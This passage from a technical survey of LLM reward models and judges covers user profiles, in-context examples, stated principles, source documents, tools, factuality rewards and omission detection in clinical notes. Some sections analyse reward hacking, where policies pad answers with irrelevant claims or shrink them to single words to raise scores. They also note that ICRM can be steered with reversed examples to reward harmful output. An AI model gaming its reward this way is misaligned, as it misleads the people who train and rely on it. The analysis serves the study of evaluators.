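The next table gives results with the full profile and an instruction to put values before style. The figures are for users with secular, self-expressive values, except the GPT-4.1 Mini figures, which are for pairs that test confidence. Ghate and colleagues found only small differences between most of these groups.

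| Model | Type | Direct answer | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Judge | 67.3 | 73.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Judge | 71.2 | 69.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Judge | 62.5 | 64.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Judge | 60.4 | 55.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen 8B | Scalar | 62.2 | – |
| Skywork-Llama 8B | Scalar | 56.7 | – |

The better scalar model is about as accurate as the small judges and less accurate than the two commercial judges. Adding a profile raised Skywork-Qwen's accuracy by 17 points, from about 45%, so the model clearly used the profile, even though it missed much of what mattered.

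The best accuracy in any setting was just under 75%. When the researchers supplied only the relevant value and style preferences, accuracy exceeded 99%. They take the gap as evidence that reward models struggle to identify the relevant parts of a profile. This is plausible, but the 99% is partly a result of how they built the benchmark, because they kept only the conversations in which GPT-4.1 chose correctly given only the relevant facts. The high figure shows that those facts are enough for a strong judge, but not that an 8-billion-parameter scalar model would do equally well with them. Some of that model's errors may therefore come from judging the responses and not from selecting the relevant facts.

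The extra statements can complicate the answer as well as hide it. One user in the benchmark says that God is not important in their life but also wants children to learn religious faith at home. GPT-4.1 Mini chose the faith-affirming response for this user when it answered directly. When it reasoned first, it listed both statements, weighed them and chose the response that the benchmark counts as correct. Writing helps in cases like this because the model can copy the few relevant statements out of a long list and then work from those. Reasoning raised accuracy by about 6 points for GPT-4.1 Mini and 2 for Qwen, but lowered it by 5 for Llama. Gemini's accuracy also fell slightly, which Ghate and colleagues attribute to the limits they set on its thinking and output length.

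Another test paired a response that fits the user's values but has the wrong style with one that has the right style but fits the values less well. Without an instruction to prioritise either values or style, all six models favoured style, by an average of 33 percentage points. The gap was largest for Skywork-Qwen, at 47 points.

The profile contains far more statements about values than about style, so the models might have overlooked the relevant value. To test this, the researchers cut the profile to four statements of each kind, including at least one relevant value. The models still favoured style, so length alone doesn't explain the preference. A more likely reason is that tone and length are visible throughout a response, while its values often have to be inferred. The profile doesn't indicate which preference matters more to the user, so choosing style isn't always a mistake, but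 it would be if a user asked about abortion and cared much more about an answer's position than its tone.

### Example preferences in the input

A developer may have examples of what a user likes without being able to describe the user's taste. Hong and colleagues trained a scalar model to work from such examples. Its input is several prompts, each followed by a chosen and a rejected response, and then the new prompt and the response to be scored. The input includes no written instructions, so the model has to infer the standard from the examples.

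The method is called ICRM, for in-context reward modelling. Its head outputs two numbers for each response: a utility u, which works like an ordinary score, and a confidence s. For responses A and B, the model computes

μ = σ(u_A − u_B)

τ = softplus(s_A) + softplus(s_B) + 1

where softplus(s) = log(1 + e^s), which turns any number into a positive one. The first formula is the Bradley-Terry probability that A is preferred. The second measures how sure the model is of that probability. Together they define a beta distribution, which is a curve over all probabilities from 0 to 1, with its mean at μ and a sharper peak when τ is larger.

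The training loss has two parts. One falls as the model gives the chosen response a higher probability. The other penalises distance from a flat curve, which represents having no idea, and its weight is λ/N, where λ is a constant and N is the number of examples. The model therefore needs more examples before it can be very confident. For a single labelled pair, the loss is lowest at

μ = (1 + N/λ) / (2 + N/λ)

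With λ = 0.1, the loss is lowest at a probability of 0.917 for one example and 0.994 for sixteen. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the probability approaches 1.

On RM-Bench, the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter ICRM model rose from 60.5% with one example to 67.6% with eight and 70.8% with 64. But an ordinary 8-billion-parameter scalar model trained on the same preference data scored 70.2% without examples, so most of ICRM's 10-point rise only brought it level with that model. RM-Bench tests for widely shared standards, such as correctness and safety, so examples can't add much that an ordinary model hasn't already learned.

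The examples matter more when the standard is unusual. Hong and colleagues reversed the labels in two safety and helpfulness datasets, so that the more harmful or dishonest response was labelled as better. ICRM's scores matched the reversed labels on up to 89% of new pairs. A scalar design can thus reverse its rankings at scoring time if training has prepared it to do so. The researchers note that this flexibility is also a risk, since anyone who controls the examples can make the model reward harmful behaviour.

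ICRM can also follow a mixture of standards. The researchers reversed anywhere from none to all of the examples and checked whether the model's choices on moral dilemmas shifted in proportion. With 64 examples, the share of reversed choices differed from the share of reversed examples by an average of 7.6 percentage points. ICRM had smaller gaps than a 4-billion-parameter Qwen judge at every number of examples compared.

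To test whether training was responsible, Hong and colleagues gave the same examples to two ordinary scalar models. Accuracy on RM-Bench fell from 70.2% to 67.8% for one and from 68.2% to 64.9% for the other. Both models could process the examples, but neither had been trained to use a list of chosen and rejected responses.

The loss function also matters. A version trained on the same examples with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss followed mixtures of standards much less closely. With 32 examples from a safety dataset, its average gap was 26 percentage points, compared with 10 for the full method.

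In a reinforcement learning trial, a small policy was trained on scores from ICRM, which had been given eight pairs of correct and incorrect mathematical solutions. The policy's accuracy on a mathematics test rose from 37.2% to 53.8%, compared with 51.4% after training with an ordinary scalar model and 50.4% with an exact-match checker. A second version of ICRM with a different value of λ gave only 50.2%, so the advantage depends on a setting that the developer has to choose.

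Examples make the evaluator's input longer, but they don't require it to generate any text. Because they come first in the input and are the same for every response, a developer can process them once and reuse the result.

### One-token answers about a stated principle

A developer who can state the standard in words can give the evaluator that statement, which takes less work than supplying examples. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA trained a model to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether a response satisfies a given principle, such as "clarity of guidance" or "avoidance of repetition". The same response can then score high when the principle in the input is accuracy and low when it is readability.

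The training data came from the written human feedback in HelpSteer3. A language model turned the feedback into principles, each with a yes or no answer, and quoted the words that supported each answer. For example, a remark that some code lacked comments became "includes inline comments: no". The researchers kept a principle only if all three people who had assessed the response made a similar point, which cut 1.2 million principles to about 100,000. After merging those with the same meaning, they had 33,000 training examples covering 1,414 principles.

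The score is the log-probability of "Yes" minus the log-probability of "No". Like the token-probability scores in *Generative Verifiers*, it amounts to a linear head on the last hidden state. Wang and colleagues call the model scalar, but it is generative under the definitions used here because the score comes from token probabilities.

The researchers compared it both with a Bradley-Terry scalar model trained on similar data and with a generative model that reasons about the principle before answering.

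| Benchmark | Bradley-Terry | One token | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, all | 78.5 | 83.6 | 86.2 |
| RM-Bench, hard comparisons | 64.2 | 80.5 | 83.4 |
| JudgeBench | 68.9 | 76.3 | 81.4 |
| PrincipleBench | 89.5 | 91.6 | 83.8 |

The one-token model's biggest gain is on the hard comparisons in RM-Bench, where the worse response is longer or better formatted. A principle such as accuracy makes the score depend less on length and formatting. The one-token model takes less than 0.1 seconds per case, while the reasoning model takes more than 10.

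In this comparison, the researchers gave the one-token model a principle suited to each benchmark category, information the Bradley-Terry model didn't have. When they used "accuracy of information" for every category instead, the one-token model's score fell to 81.9% on RM-Bench and 70.9% on JudgeBench. It still beat the Bradley-Terry model, but its lead on JudgeBench shrank from 7.4 points to 2.0. Much of its original lead on JudgeBench came from choosing the right principle, which a developer would have to do for each kind of prompt.

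The same researchers built the PrincipleBench benchmark from human labels on qualities such as clarity, relevance and repetition. It is a weak test of whether a model follows a principle. The Bradley-Terry model reached 89.5% without being told which principle to apply, so in most pairs the response that satisfies the principle must also be the better one overall. On the pineapple pairs, by contrast, a model without the context would score about 50%.

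Wang and colleagues suggest that the reasoning model scored low on PrincipleBench because models trained to reason about mathematics and code concentrate on correctness even when the principle concerns something else. But the one-token version started from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and the reasoning version from a Qwen model with 32 billion, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference in scores.

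### Separating architecture from training

In several of these experiments, changing the training but not the architecture had large effects. Training on context reversals raised Mistral RM's accuracy with a stated criterion by 12 points. Pitis and colleagues also tested a generative model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which scored 67.9% with a criterion before instruction training and 85.0% after it.

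There is much less evidence that the scalar head itself has an effect. EVALUESTEER includes a judge and a scalar model that are both based on Llama 3.1 8B. The judge scored 3.7 points higher than the scalar model when it answered directly and 1.3 points lower when it reasoned first. When the input included only the user's style preferences, the scalar model scored 58.1% and the judge scored 54.7% answering directly. The study's two scalar models differed by 5.5 points, more than the Llama judge and scalar model did. The Llama comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the scalar head, because the scalar model had extra training on ordinary preference data, which may have weakened its ability to follow instructions.

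One architectural limit of a scalar model here is that it can't write down the relevant facts from a long profile before using them. GPT-4.1 Mini's gain from reasoning suggests that this limit can reduce accuracy, although the Llama judge's loss shows that a model has to be good at such reasoning to benefit. A developer could work around the limit by having a generative model extract the relevant facts and giving them to a scalar model along with each response. The generative model would then write once per prompt instead of once per response.

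Large judges can often follow a new instruction without further training. To get the same from a scalar model, a developer needs training data in which the context changes which response is better. Ordinary preference data rarely provides this, since most pairs have the same winner in any context. To measure how much of the remaining gap is due to architecture, researchers would need to train a scalar model and a reasoning model from the same starting point on the same long profiles, then test both on new users. Neither EVALUESTEER nor the earlier work by Pitis and colleagues includes that comparison.

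## Giving the evaluator sources, reference answers and tools

A criterion or a user profile describes what a good response should be like. To judge whether a response is true or faithful to a document, the evaluator may also need facts that appear in neither the prompt nor the response.

### Cases that look the same

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a user who asked the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. A system retrieved three passages and replied that the cost could not be determined from them, although one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot, possibly up to $500. A judge shown only the reply found no error in any of three runs. It found the error when the researchers added the passages.

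The reply would be the same text if the passages really had said nothing about cost. Suppose the two situations are equally common, and an evaluator that sees only the reply calls it wrong with probability q. When the reply is wrong, the evaluator is right with probability q. When the reply is correct, the evaluator is right with probability 1 − q. Its overall accuracy is

½q + ½(1 − q) = ½

The q cancels, so the result is the same whether q comes from a single pass, a long chain of thought or a vote of 32 judgements. Processing an input cannot add information about the world that the input doesn't carry, a general result known in information theory as the data-processing inequality. If one situation is more common, the evaluator can beat 50% by always assuming that one, but then it is wrong every time the other occurs.

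However, an evaluator can also use knowledge stored in its weights. A judge that learned in training that Canberra is the capital of Australia can reject "Sydney" without being given a document. But it can't determine from its training what three passages retrieved a minute ago contain.

Stored knowledge is also unreliable. In one of Kumar and colleagues' tests, a judge without any source rejected 20% of correct answers when it was given only the answer, and 54% when it was also given the question. The question may have led the judge to produce its own answer from memory and reject anything different, although the two prompts were also worded differently. Tools also avoid the limit, by fetching the missing information and adding it to the input.

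### What the source adds

Kumar and colleagues measured the effect on public datasets by running the same judge with the same instructions, with and without the source. Their main measure is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of bad items the judge flags and the share of good items it doesn't flag, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Test | Without source | With source |
|---|---|---|
| Claims about documents (three judges) | 0.565–0.587 | 0.775–0.795 |
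| News summaries | 0.565 | 0.769 |
| Answers to questions | 0.645 | 0.852 |
| Dialogue | 0.614 | 0.639 |
| Summaries of long documents | 0.689 | 0.700 |

The three judges in the first row were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The most expensive costs 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, yet the best judge without the document scored well below the worst judge with it. Three judges are too few to rule out that a better model could narrow the gap.

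On the news summaries, the source article helped by reducing false alarms. Without it, the judge flagged 93% of the wrong sentences but also 80% of the correct ones. With it, the judge flagged 84% of the wrong sentences and 31% of the correct ones. The source added little for dialogue and long documents. On two sets of translations out of English, the share of errors the judge found fell by 7 to 11 percentage points when it had the source.

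Before running their experiments, the researchers wrote down 83 testable predictions, many of them derived from cybernetics, the theory of how systems regulate themselves. Of the 81 they tested, only 32 met the target, although 50 went in the predicted direction, and most of the numerical predictions from the theory failed. They kept the predictions in a private repository, so outsiders can't yet confirm when the predictions were written. The argument about identical inputs doesn't depend on those predictions, but it shows only that some errors are undetectable, and how many there are in practice has to be measured.

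Kumar and colleagues didn't test a scalar reward model. Their closest test used a small entailment model, which estimates whether a statement follows from a text without generating any text itself. A program split each response into claims, compared them with sentences in the source and combined the results. On 390 answers based on retrieved material, this method found 92.7% of the marked errors, compared with 91.5% for a judge given the same source, and raised fewer false alarms. It failed on summaries that paraphrase their source, where its balanced accuracy was 0.522. So an evaluator can use a source without writing a critique, though this one made many separate comparisons, whereas a scalar model makes a single pass.

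For an agent, which carries out a task over many steps, the source includes the record of its actions. If a coding agent reports that all the tests passed, an evaluator needs this record to check whether the agent ran them. None of the datasets in these experiments includes such records. Kumar and colleagues point out that the paper on Agent-as-a-Judge, an earlier evaluator that reads them, didn't compare the same judge with and without the record.

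### How much of the source, and which part

A document that merely looks relevant can make a judge worse. Kumar and colleagues replaced the retrieved passages for some answers with passages belonging to other questions. The share of errors found rose from 61% without a source to 76%, but false alarms rose too, from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. With the right passages, the judge found 92% of the errors and raised 7.5 false alarms. The wrong passages made it complain more, and some of the extra complaints happened to hit real errors. (A small language model decided which complaints matched which marked errors, so the shares are approximate.)

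Adding two, five or ten irrelevant documents to the right source had a much smaller effect, lowering the share of errors the judge found by 2 to 5 percentage points.

The judge could also find most errors with surprisingly little of the source. In a test on 166 answers, it found 90.8% of the errors when given only the three source sentences closest to each claim (about 11% of the text), compared with 92.7% when given the full source. False alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer, enough to miss the researchers' target. With the full source, numbering its sentences and requiring a citation for each reported error lowered false alarms to 2.88.

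Asking the judge to restate the source before judging didn't help. On summaries of long documents, balanced accuracy fell from 0.700 to 0.665, even though the restatements were mostly faithful. Writing more doesn't necessarily help a judge use a source better. Copying out the relevant statements helped one judge in the earlier example of a long user profile, but a restatement can also leave out the detail that matters.

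### Acting on uninformed feedback

An evaluator that lacks the source can miss errors, and it can also make a response worse if a model acts on its feedback. In another experiment, two open models wrote a total of 1,080 responses to prompts with requirements that a program could check, such as a word limit. A judge gave feedback on each response, the model revised it, and the program counted how many of the 1,664 requirements the revised responses met.

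| Feedback | Requirements met |
|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% |
| From a judge that saw only the response | 70% |
| None, just an instruction to revise | 87% |
| From a judge that also saw the prompt | 88% |
| The program's own list of failures | 90% |

Revising after feedback from the uninformed judge fixed 90 unmet requirements and broke 331 that had been met. The judge had wrongly complained about 185 of the broken ones. The other 146 broke as a side effect of other changes. In a three-round version with 300 of the responses, the share of requirements met fell every round, from 85.1% to 73.1%, 70.6% and 68.3%.

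This test was unusually harsh because the judge didn't see the user's request. In a follow-up on the same 300 responses, the judge saw the request with the requirements removed, as if they were in a separate system prompt. The share of requirements met still fell by 8 points.

On other tasks the comparison is less clear. For question answering, where the judge saw the question but not the supporting facts, accuracy fell from 77% to 73% with the judge's feedback and to 74% with a bare instruction to revise. For arithmetic, the bare instruction lowered accuracy the most, from 88% to 69%, while the uninformed judge's feedback lowered it only to 85%. Part of the harm can therefore come from asking a model to change answers that were already right.

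These models revised their responses without any change to their weights, so the experiment doesn't measure what happens in reinforcement learning. Kumar and colleagues also tried giving the model only a score from 1 to 5, and it improved less than when it was simply told to revise. The same judge produced the score, so this result concerns the form of the feedback. It provides little evidence about scalar reward models, whose scores normally go to a training algorithm and not to the policy as text.

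### Comparing a response with a reference answer

A reference answer lets the evaluator check whether two answers agree instead of working out what is right. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Crossing the Reward Bridge* that this is usually easier, because judging without a reference can be as hard as finding the first mistake in a solution. They gave two language models reference answers written by experts and compared the models' verdicts. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was above 0.86 for mathematics and above 0.88 for university exam questions in many subjects. The two models could still make the same errors.

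A short program can often compare an output with the reference answer, but not always. Su and colleagues found that only 60.3% of their mathematics problems had a single numerical answer that simple rules could check, compared with 45.4% in the set covering many subjects.

For the rest, they use a generative reward model that writes 1 if the response matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't. The reward can be that digit or, as in other token-probability scoring, roughly the probability that the model writes 1. The model's input includes the question, the reference and only the last line of the response, so a solution that reaches the right answer through invalid steps gets full reward.

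Reference answers work best when there is only one right answer. On factual questions, Kumar and colleagues' judge scored 0.919 in balanced accuracy with the reference answer and 0.852 with the supporting facts. On news summaries, a human-written reference didn't help on its own; the judge scored 0.552 with it and 0.565 with no added material. Adding the reference to the article lowered the score from 0.769 to 0.618 and raised the share of correct sentences the judge wrongly flagged from 31% to 70%. A good summary can mention facts that another good summary leaves out, and the judge apparently treated such facts as errors even though the article supported them.

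### Running code before the verdict

Even with a reference answer, an evaluator may need to do a calculation, because a response might give a formula where the reference gives a number, or use different units. Feng, An and colleagues (2025), in *CoSineVerifier*, collected about 63,000 cases in which language models disagreed about whether an answer matched its reference. Calculation errors were the largest group, at 25%.

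The researchers, mostly from the recruitment company BOSS Zhipin, trained a model with 4 billion parameters to use a Python interpreter and a unit converter. The model first determines whether a tool is needed. If so, it writes the code or conversion request, and a separate program runs it and returns the result. The model then outputs a verdict. They also trained versions that answer with a single token. The table shows accuracy on three sets of answers with references.

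| Verifier | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard | SCI-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token, 4B | 95.7 | 85.4 | 85.9 |
| One token, 32B | 95.7 | 90.0 | 86.4 |
| Tools, 4B | 96.6 | 91.9 | 89.7 |

One token is nearly enough for the evaluator to score ordinary cases. Tools seem to help on hard cases, but the evaluator with tools also started from a different model and had extra reinforcement learning, so the tools may not account for the whole difference in performance.

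A model needs to know how to use a tool as well as have access to it. The share of verdicts involving a tool that were correct rose from 76.9% before reinforcement learning to 90.0% afterwards. The reward was 1 for a correct verdict, plus 0.5 if the model had used a tool, and −0.5 for a wrong verdict reached without one. This scheme teaches the model to use tools, but it also rewards a pointless calculation whenever the verdict is correct.

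In *AgentV-RL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) built a verifier that checks mathematical solutions without a reference answer. It checks each solution twice, once forwards from the problem to the conclusion and once backwards from the conclusion to the conditions it depends on. In each check, the model first lists the steps it will verify, without judging them. It then works through the list and can pause up to three times to write Python code, which the system runs before the model continues. Finally, it reviews its findings and answers "True" or "False". The score is the probability of "True", averaged over the two checks.

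The next table shows the percentage of problems solved when each evaluator chose among 128 solutions.

| Evaluator | MATH500 | Gaokao2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar, whole solution, 70B | 55.4 | 44.4 |
| Scalar, step by step, 7B | 70.2 | 54.3 |
| Judge, 4B | 72.4 | 51.9 |
| Forward and backward checks, no tools, 4B | 77.4 | 55.1 |
| Forward and backward checks with Python, 4B | 79.0 | 57.4 |

On MATH500, most of the improvement over the ordinary judge came from the checking procedure and its training. Python added 1.6 points, or eight problems out of 500. It added 2.3 points on Gaokao2023, a set of Chinese exam problems.

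The paper's main result is that the verifier with tools beat an 8-billion-parameter scalar model by 25.2 points on MATH500. That scalar model scores whole solutions and was built for general preferences. A scalar model trained to score each step of a mathematical solution came within 9 points of the verifier, and on easier school problems it beat the verifier, 95.4% to 93.3%. Much of the apparent difference between scalar and generative models is therefore explained by training for the task. The verifier with tools also wrote more and took longer than the ordinary judge. In tests that processed 128 solutions at a time, it wrote about 8,300 tokens per solution and took 323 seconds, compared with 2,600 tokens and 119 seconds for the judge.

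### Deciding what to look up

Zhang and colleagues also tested their verifier with web search on answers to 150 questions that require facts from more than one page. It judged 66% of the answers correctly, compared with 40% for its base model. A text-only judge with 24 billion parameters reached 63%, so the benefit of searching is uncertain here.

A scalar model can't search like this, because its only output is a number and a search query is text. It can still read search results if other software puts them in the input. The simplest way to do this is a fixed search that uses the prompt and the response as the query, but this works badly when one search depends on the result of another. For example, to check a response's claim that the architect of a certain bridge was born in Lyon, the evaluator may have to find out who the architect was before it can look up where that person was born.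 A developer could have a generative model do the searching and a scalar model do the scoring, but the generative model would then choose what the scalar model reads.

A generative evaluator can be given sources by a fixed retrieval procedure instead of choosing its own searches, as in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers first search the web for each training prompt, using a response already in their dataset as the query, and store up to ten pages. During training, a keyword search picks the eight stored passages that best match the prompt and the policy's new response. A generative verifier then looks for contradictions between the passages and the response. The reward is 0 if it finds any and 1 otherwise.

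This procedure therefore doesn't penalize an invented detail that none of the eight passages mentions. The verifier doesn't have to write a query, so a scalar model could in principle replace it, although the researchers didn't try one.

### Rewards for true statements

Checking claims against documents rewards the policy for true statements, even if they aren't useful. Chen and colleagues compared their reward with two others by training the same 8-billion-parameter policy on each. One was a judge's rating of overall quality, made without documents. The other was VeriScore, which splits a response into claims and counts how many the retrieved evidence supports. The table gives the share of false claims in long answers and the win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness.

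| Reward | False claims (%) | AlpacaEval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 61.9 | 54.7 |
| Judge without documents | 65.4 | 55.0 |
| VeriScore | 40.6 | 42.2 |
| No contradiction, 0 or 1 | 37.5 | 53.9 |

Training on the judge's scores slightly increased false claims. The judge lacked documents and had a broader question to answer, and either could explain the increase. Training on VeriScore reduced false claims but made the answers less helpful. Chen and colleagues found that a policy could raise its VeriScore by adding irrelevant facts or vague, trivially true statements.

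Rewarding responses for having no contradictions removes the gain from adding easy facts, but it also favours short answers. If each claim is independently true with probability 0.95, a response with ten claims has no errors 60% of the time, and one with twenty only 36%. In biographies, training reduced the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6, while the average number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. This result depended on a penalty for moving too far from the original policy. When the penalty was too weak, the policy wrote very short, uninformative answers.

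In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce five methods of training models for factual accuracy, but none fully matched its published results. When the researchers used each method to train the same 8-billion-parameter model, with smaller budgets than the original studies, they found almost no significant gains over the model without that training. Some of the researchers work at the fact-checking company Factiverse.

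One of the methods, FactGRPO, shows how a reward can favour length. If a response makes T claims and the evidence supports S of them, the main part of its reward is

S / (1 + T)

A response with four supported claims out of five gets 4/6, or 0.67. A response with sixteen out of twenty gets 16/21, or 0.76, even though the proportion of supported claims is the same. An irrelevant supported claim counts as much as a relevant one. The full reward also has a term for relevance, but Amatya and colleagues found that it contributed little.

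They found claims that were supported but irrelevant in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies and describe this as reward hacking. The evidence that training caused these claims is mixed. Every method that gave long answers had them in at least 36% of its biographies. Excluding irrelevant claims lowered the share of supported claims by 4.1 points for FactGRPO's biographies and 6.8 points for the untrained model's. On general instructions, the drop was larger for FactGRPO, at 15.3 points compared with 12.7 for the untrained model. The reward does give credit for irrelevant claims, but this short training run doesn't show that the policy learned to make more of them overall.

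Another method, FAITH, accepted a policy's answer if the expected answer contained it, so a fragment of the expected answer could pass. The resulting policy often answered with a single word, even when the user had asked for a biography. Scores that don't measure how much a response says can make this look like an improvement. On the biographies, FAITH had the highest share of supported claims but averaged 0.4 supported claims per response.

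The score also depends on which evidence the evaluator is given. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 percentage points for the methods that gave long answers, and the ranking of the methods changed. A true claim that the evidence doesn't mention counts the same as a false one. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand, and where they agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected.

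### When the source is very long

Giving an evaluator too much source material can make its judgments less accurate. In *LongRM*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models can judge responses that depend on documents of up to 128,000 tokens. In an initial test of four generative models on two tasks, most did well with documents under 1,000 tokens. At 4,000 tokens, all four scored below 50%, the score expected from guessing.

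The full benchmark gives a less uniform picture. The table shows accuracy in choosing the better of two responses, for documents of different lengths.

| Model | 4,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.9 | 56.5 | 80.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 61.4 | 64.2 | 80.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.9 | 32.8 | 36.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 53.9 | 23.4 | 25.2 |
| Qwen3 8B, trained on long documents | 60.3 | 53.3 | 87.0 |

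Scores far below 50% can't come from misjudging alone, since random guessing would do better. Tang and colleagues found that models often failed to follow the required output format on long inputs, so some verdicts counted as errors were missing or unusable. In other cases, the verdict contradicted the model's own explanation.

Training fixed much of this. To get reliable examples, the researchers gave a strong model only the relevant parts of a document and had it judge the responses. They then put the rest of the document back and trained the smaller model to reach the same judgement from the full text. Further training favoured judgements whose explanations matched their verdicts. The improvement in the last row shows that the earlier failure was not a fixed limit of generative models. The trained model did slightly worse on ordinary short inputs, where its RewardBench score fell from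 81.5% to 78.1%.

The researchers also trained two scalar models on long documents. The models gained only about 2 points, which Tang and colleagues attribute partly to the models' already high accuracy. A scalar model always returns a usable number, so it can't lose points for a badly formatted verdict, but the number can still be wrong if the model misses the one relevant passage in a long document.

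## Detecting what a response leaves out

An evaluator can point to the words that make a response wrong, but to find an omission, it has to work out what the response should contain and then notice that part of it is missing. Evaluators often can't do this at all without the source, and they also miss omissions when they have the whole source.

An LLM judge can miss an omission even when it has the source text. For example, a doctor presses below a patient's right ribs and the patient's breath catches. This is a positive Murphy's sign, which suggests an inflamed gallbladder. The transcript of the consultation includes the finding, but the clinical note doesn't. The note reads normally, and everything in it is true. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, gave a judge a transcript and a note with this kind of gap, and the judge passed the note.

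### Finding deleted lines

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested a simpler version of the problem by giving language models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, then asking which lines were missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and code changes. A short program could solve the task perfectly. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned before answering, its average F1 score was 69.6%, with 96.0% on number sequences and 40.0% on code changes.

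Models were much better at finding additions than omissions. When the researchers inserted lines instead of deleting them, all three models tested scored nearly 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code. However, the inserted lines came from Harry Potter, so their subject matter also made them stand out. The comparison probably exaggerates how much harder omissions are to find.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism that lets a language model draw on information from other positions in its input. A deleted line has no position in the copy for the model to attend to. To test this, they put a "missing line" marker at each gap. Claude's score without reasoning rose from 66.9% to 83.3% overall, and from 35.7% to 64.9% on code. This fits their explanation, but the marker also shows the model where each gap is, which would make the task easier whatever the cause of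 the difficulty.

### Missing facts in clinical notes

An evaluator usually has to compare meanings because it rarely has a near-identical original, as when it checks a clinical note against a long conversation. Fox and colleagues tested this with simulated consultations. They work at Composo, a company that builds evaluation tools commercially, and they designed one of the methods they recommend.

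They first looked for existing notes to use as a standard, but all 98 reference notes they audited differed materially from their transcripts. So they listed the facts that each transcript establishes and repaired the notes to match. They then made flawed copies, each with one fact removed, added or altered. The evaluation set has 293 omissions and 202 additions or alterations, from 112 consultations.

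The researchers tested eight judge designs. Each checked accuracy alone or both accuracy and completeness, gave a yes/no verdict or a score from 0 to 10, and judged each note once or eight times. The next table shows how often four of these designs scored the flawed note below its complete version. A tie counts as half, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Judge | Added or altered facts | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
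| Accuracy, yes/no, once | 0.875 | 0.500 |
| Accuracy and completeness, yes/no, once | 0.792 | 0.539 |
| Accuracy and completeness, score, once | 0.895 | 0.585 |
| Accuracy and completeness, score, eight times | 0.939 | 0.634 |

Across all eight judge designs, run on a GPT model without reasoning, results ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts and from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. Two of the designs showed a similar gap on a Gemini model. One reached about 0.95 for added or altered facts and 0.55 for omissions, and the other reached about 0.96 and 0.68.

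In practice a judge sees one note, with no complete version for comparison. The best design in the table flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete ones, so its flags were almost useless. Asking the one-shot yes/no judge for completeness raised the share of notes with omissions that it flagged from 9.6% to 40.3%, but it also raised the share of complete notes flagged from 8.9% to 31.8%. Most of the change came from the judge flagging more notes overall, whether or not they were complete.

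### Listing the facts before checking the note

Asking whether a clinical note records a positive Murphy's sign gives a judge something specific to look for, while asking whether anything is missing does not. Fox and colleagues therefore built a pipeline in which one model reads only the transcript and lists about 39 facts, and another model decides whether each fact is present in the note.

To find out which part of this procedure helps, they gave an ordinary judge a fact list, a reasoning budget or both, and compared the results on 131 omissions.

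| Design | Omissions |
|---|---|
| One overall score | 0.570 |
| One overall score, with fact list | 0.634 |
| One overall score, with reasoning | 0.670 |
| One overall score, with fact list and reasoning | 0.699 |
| A verdict on each listed fact, without reasoning | 0.786 |

Adding the fact list to the judge's prompt accounts for about a third of the difference between the ordinary judge and the pipeline, and requiring a separate verdict on each fact accounts for the rest. The two versions with the list in the prompt were each run only once, so their figures are less certain.

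Averaging the verdicts into a score for the whole note hides an omission, because one missing fact out of 38 lowers the average by only 2.6 percentage points. The researchers instead had a model grade the importance of each fact in advance, and they flagged a note if any critical fact was missing. On the same verdicts, this rule caught 20.6% of the notes with omissions, while averaging caught 7.6% at the same false-alarm rate.

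On the full evaluation set, the rule caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 2.7% of the complete ones. A cheaper method puts the whole procedure into one prompt, written by an automatic optimiser, and the judge lists the facts and checks each one. With reasoning, this method caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 6.2% of the complete ones. It costs about 5 cents per note, compared with 45 cents for the pipeline, but it returns only a score, whereas the pipeline identifies the missing fact.

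Both methods almost always failed when the deleted fact still appeared elsewhere in the note, for instance when the diagnosis mentioned a finding that had been deleted from the examination section. The pipeline's rule caught none of 57 such cases, and the single prompt caught four. Fox and colleagues argue that these notes are still incomplete because the remaining mention was nearly always under a different heading, so a reader would have to go through the whole note to find it.

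Looking only for missing facts also makes an evaluator worse at detecting invented ones, because an invented fact doesn't remove anything from the list. The pipeline's average score was lower for the flawed note than for the complete one in only 66% of the pairs with added or altered facts. The pipeline would need a separate accuracy check.

The pipeline may have an unfair advantage in this test because the researchers also built the test notes by listing facts from the transcript. A simpler fact-listing method with different prompts did about as well on the same pairs, so that advantage is less likely to be the main explanation for the pipeline's results. The results did not carry over well to 261 notes from commercial products, where false alarms rose to 22.4% for the pipeline and 44.2% for the single prompt. Some of these may be real omissions that the earlier review missed. With a stricter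 threshold, the single prompt caught 32.2% of the notes with known omissions and had a false alarm rate of 5.2%.

### When there is no source to list from

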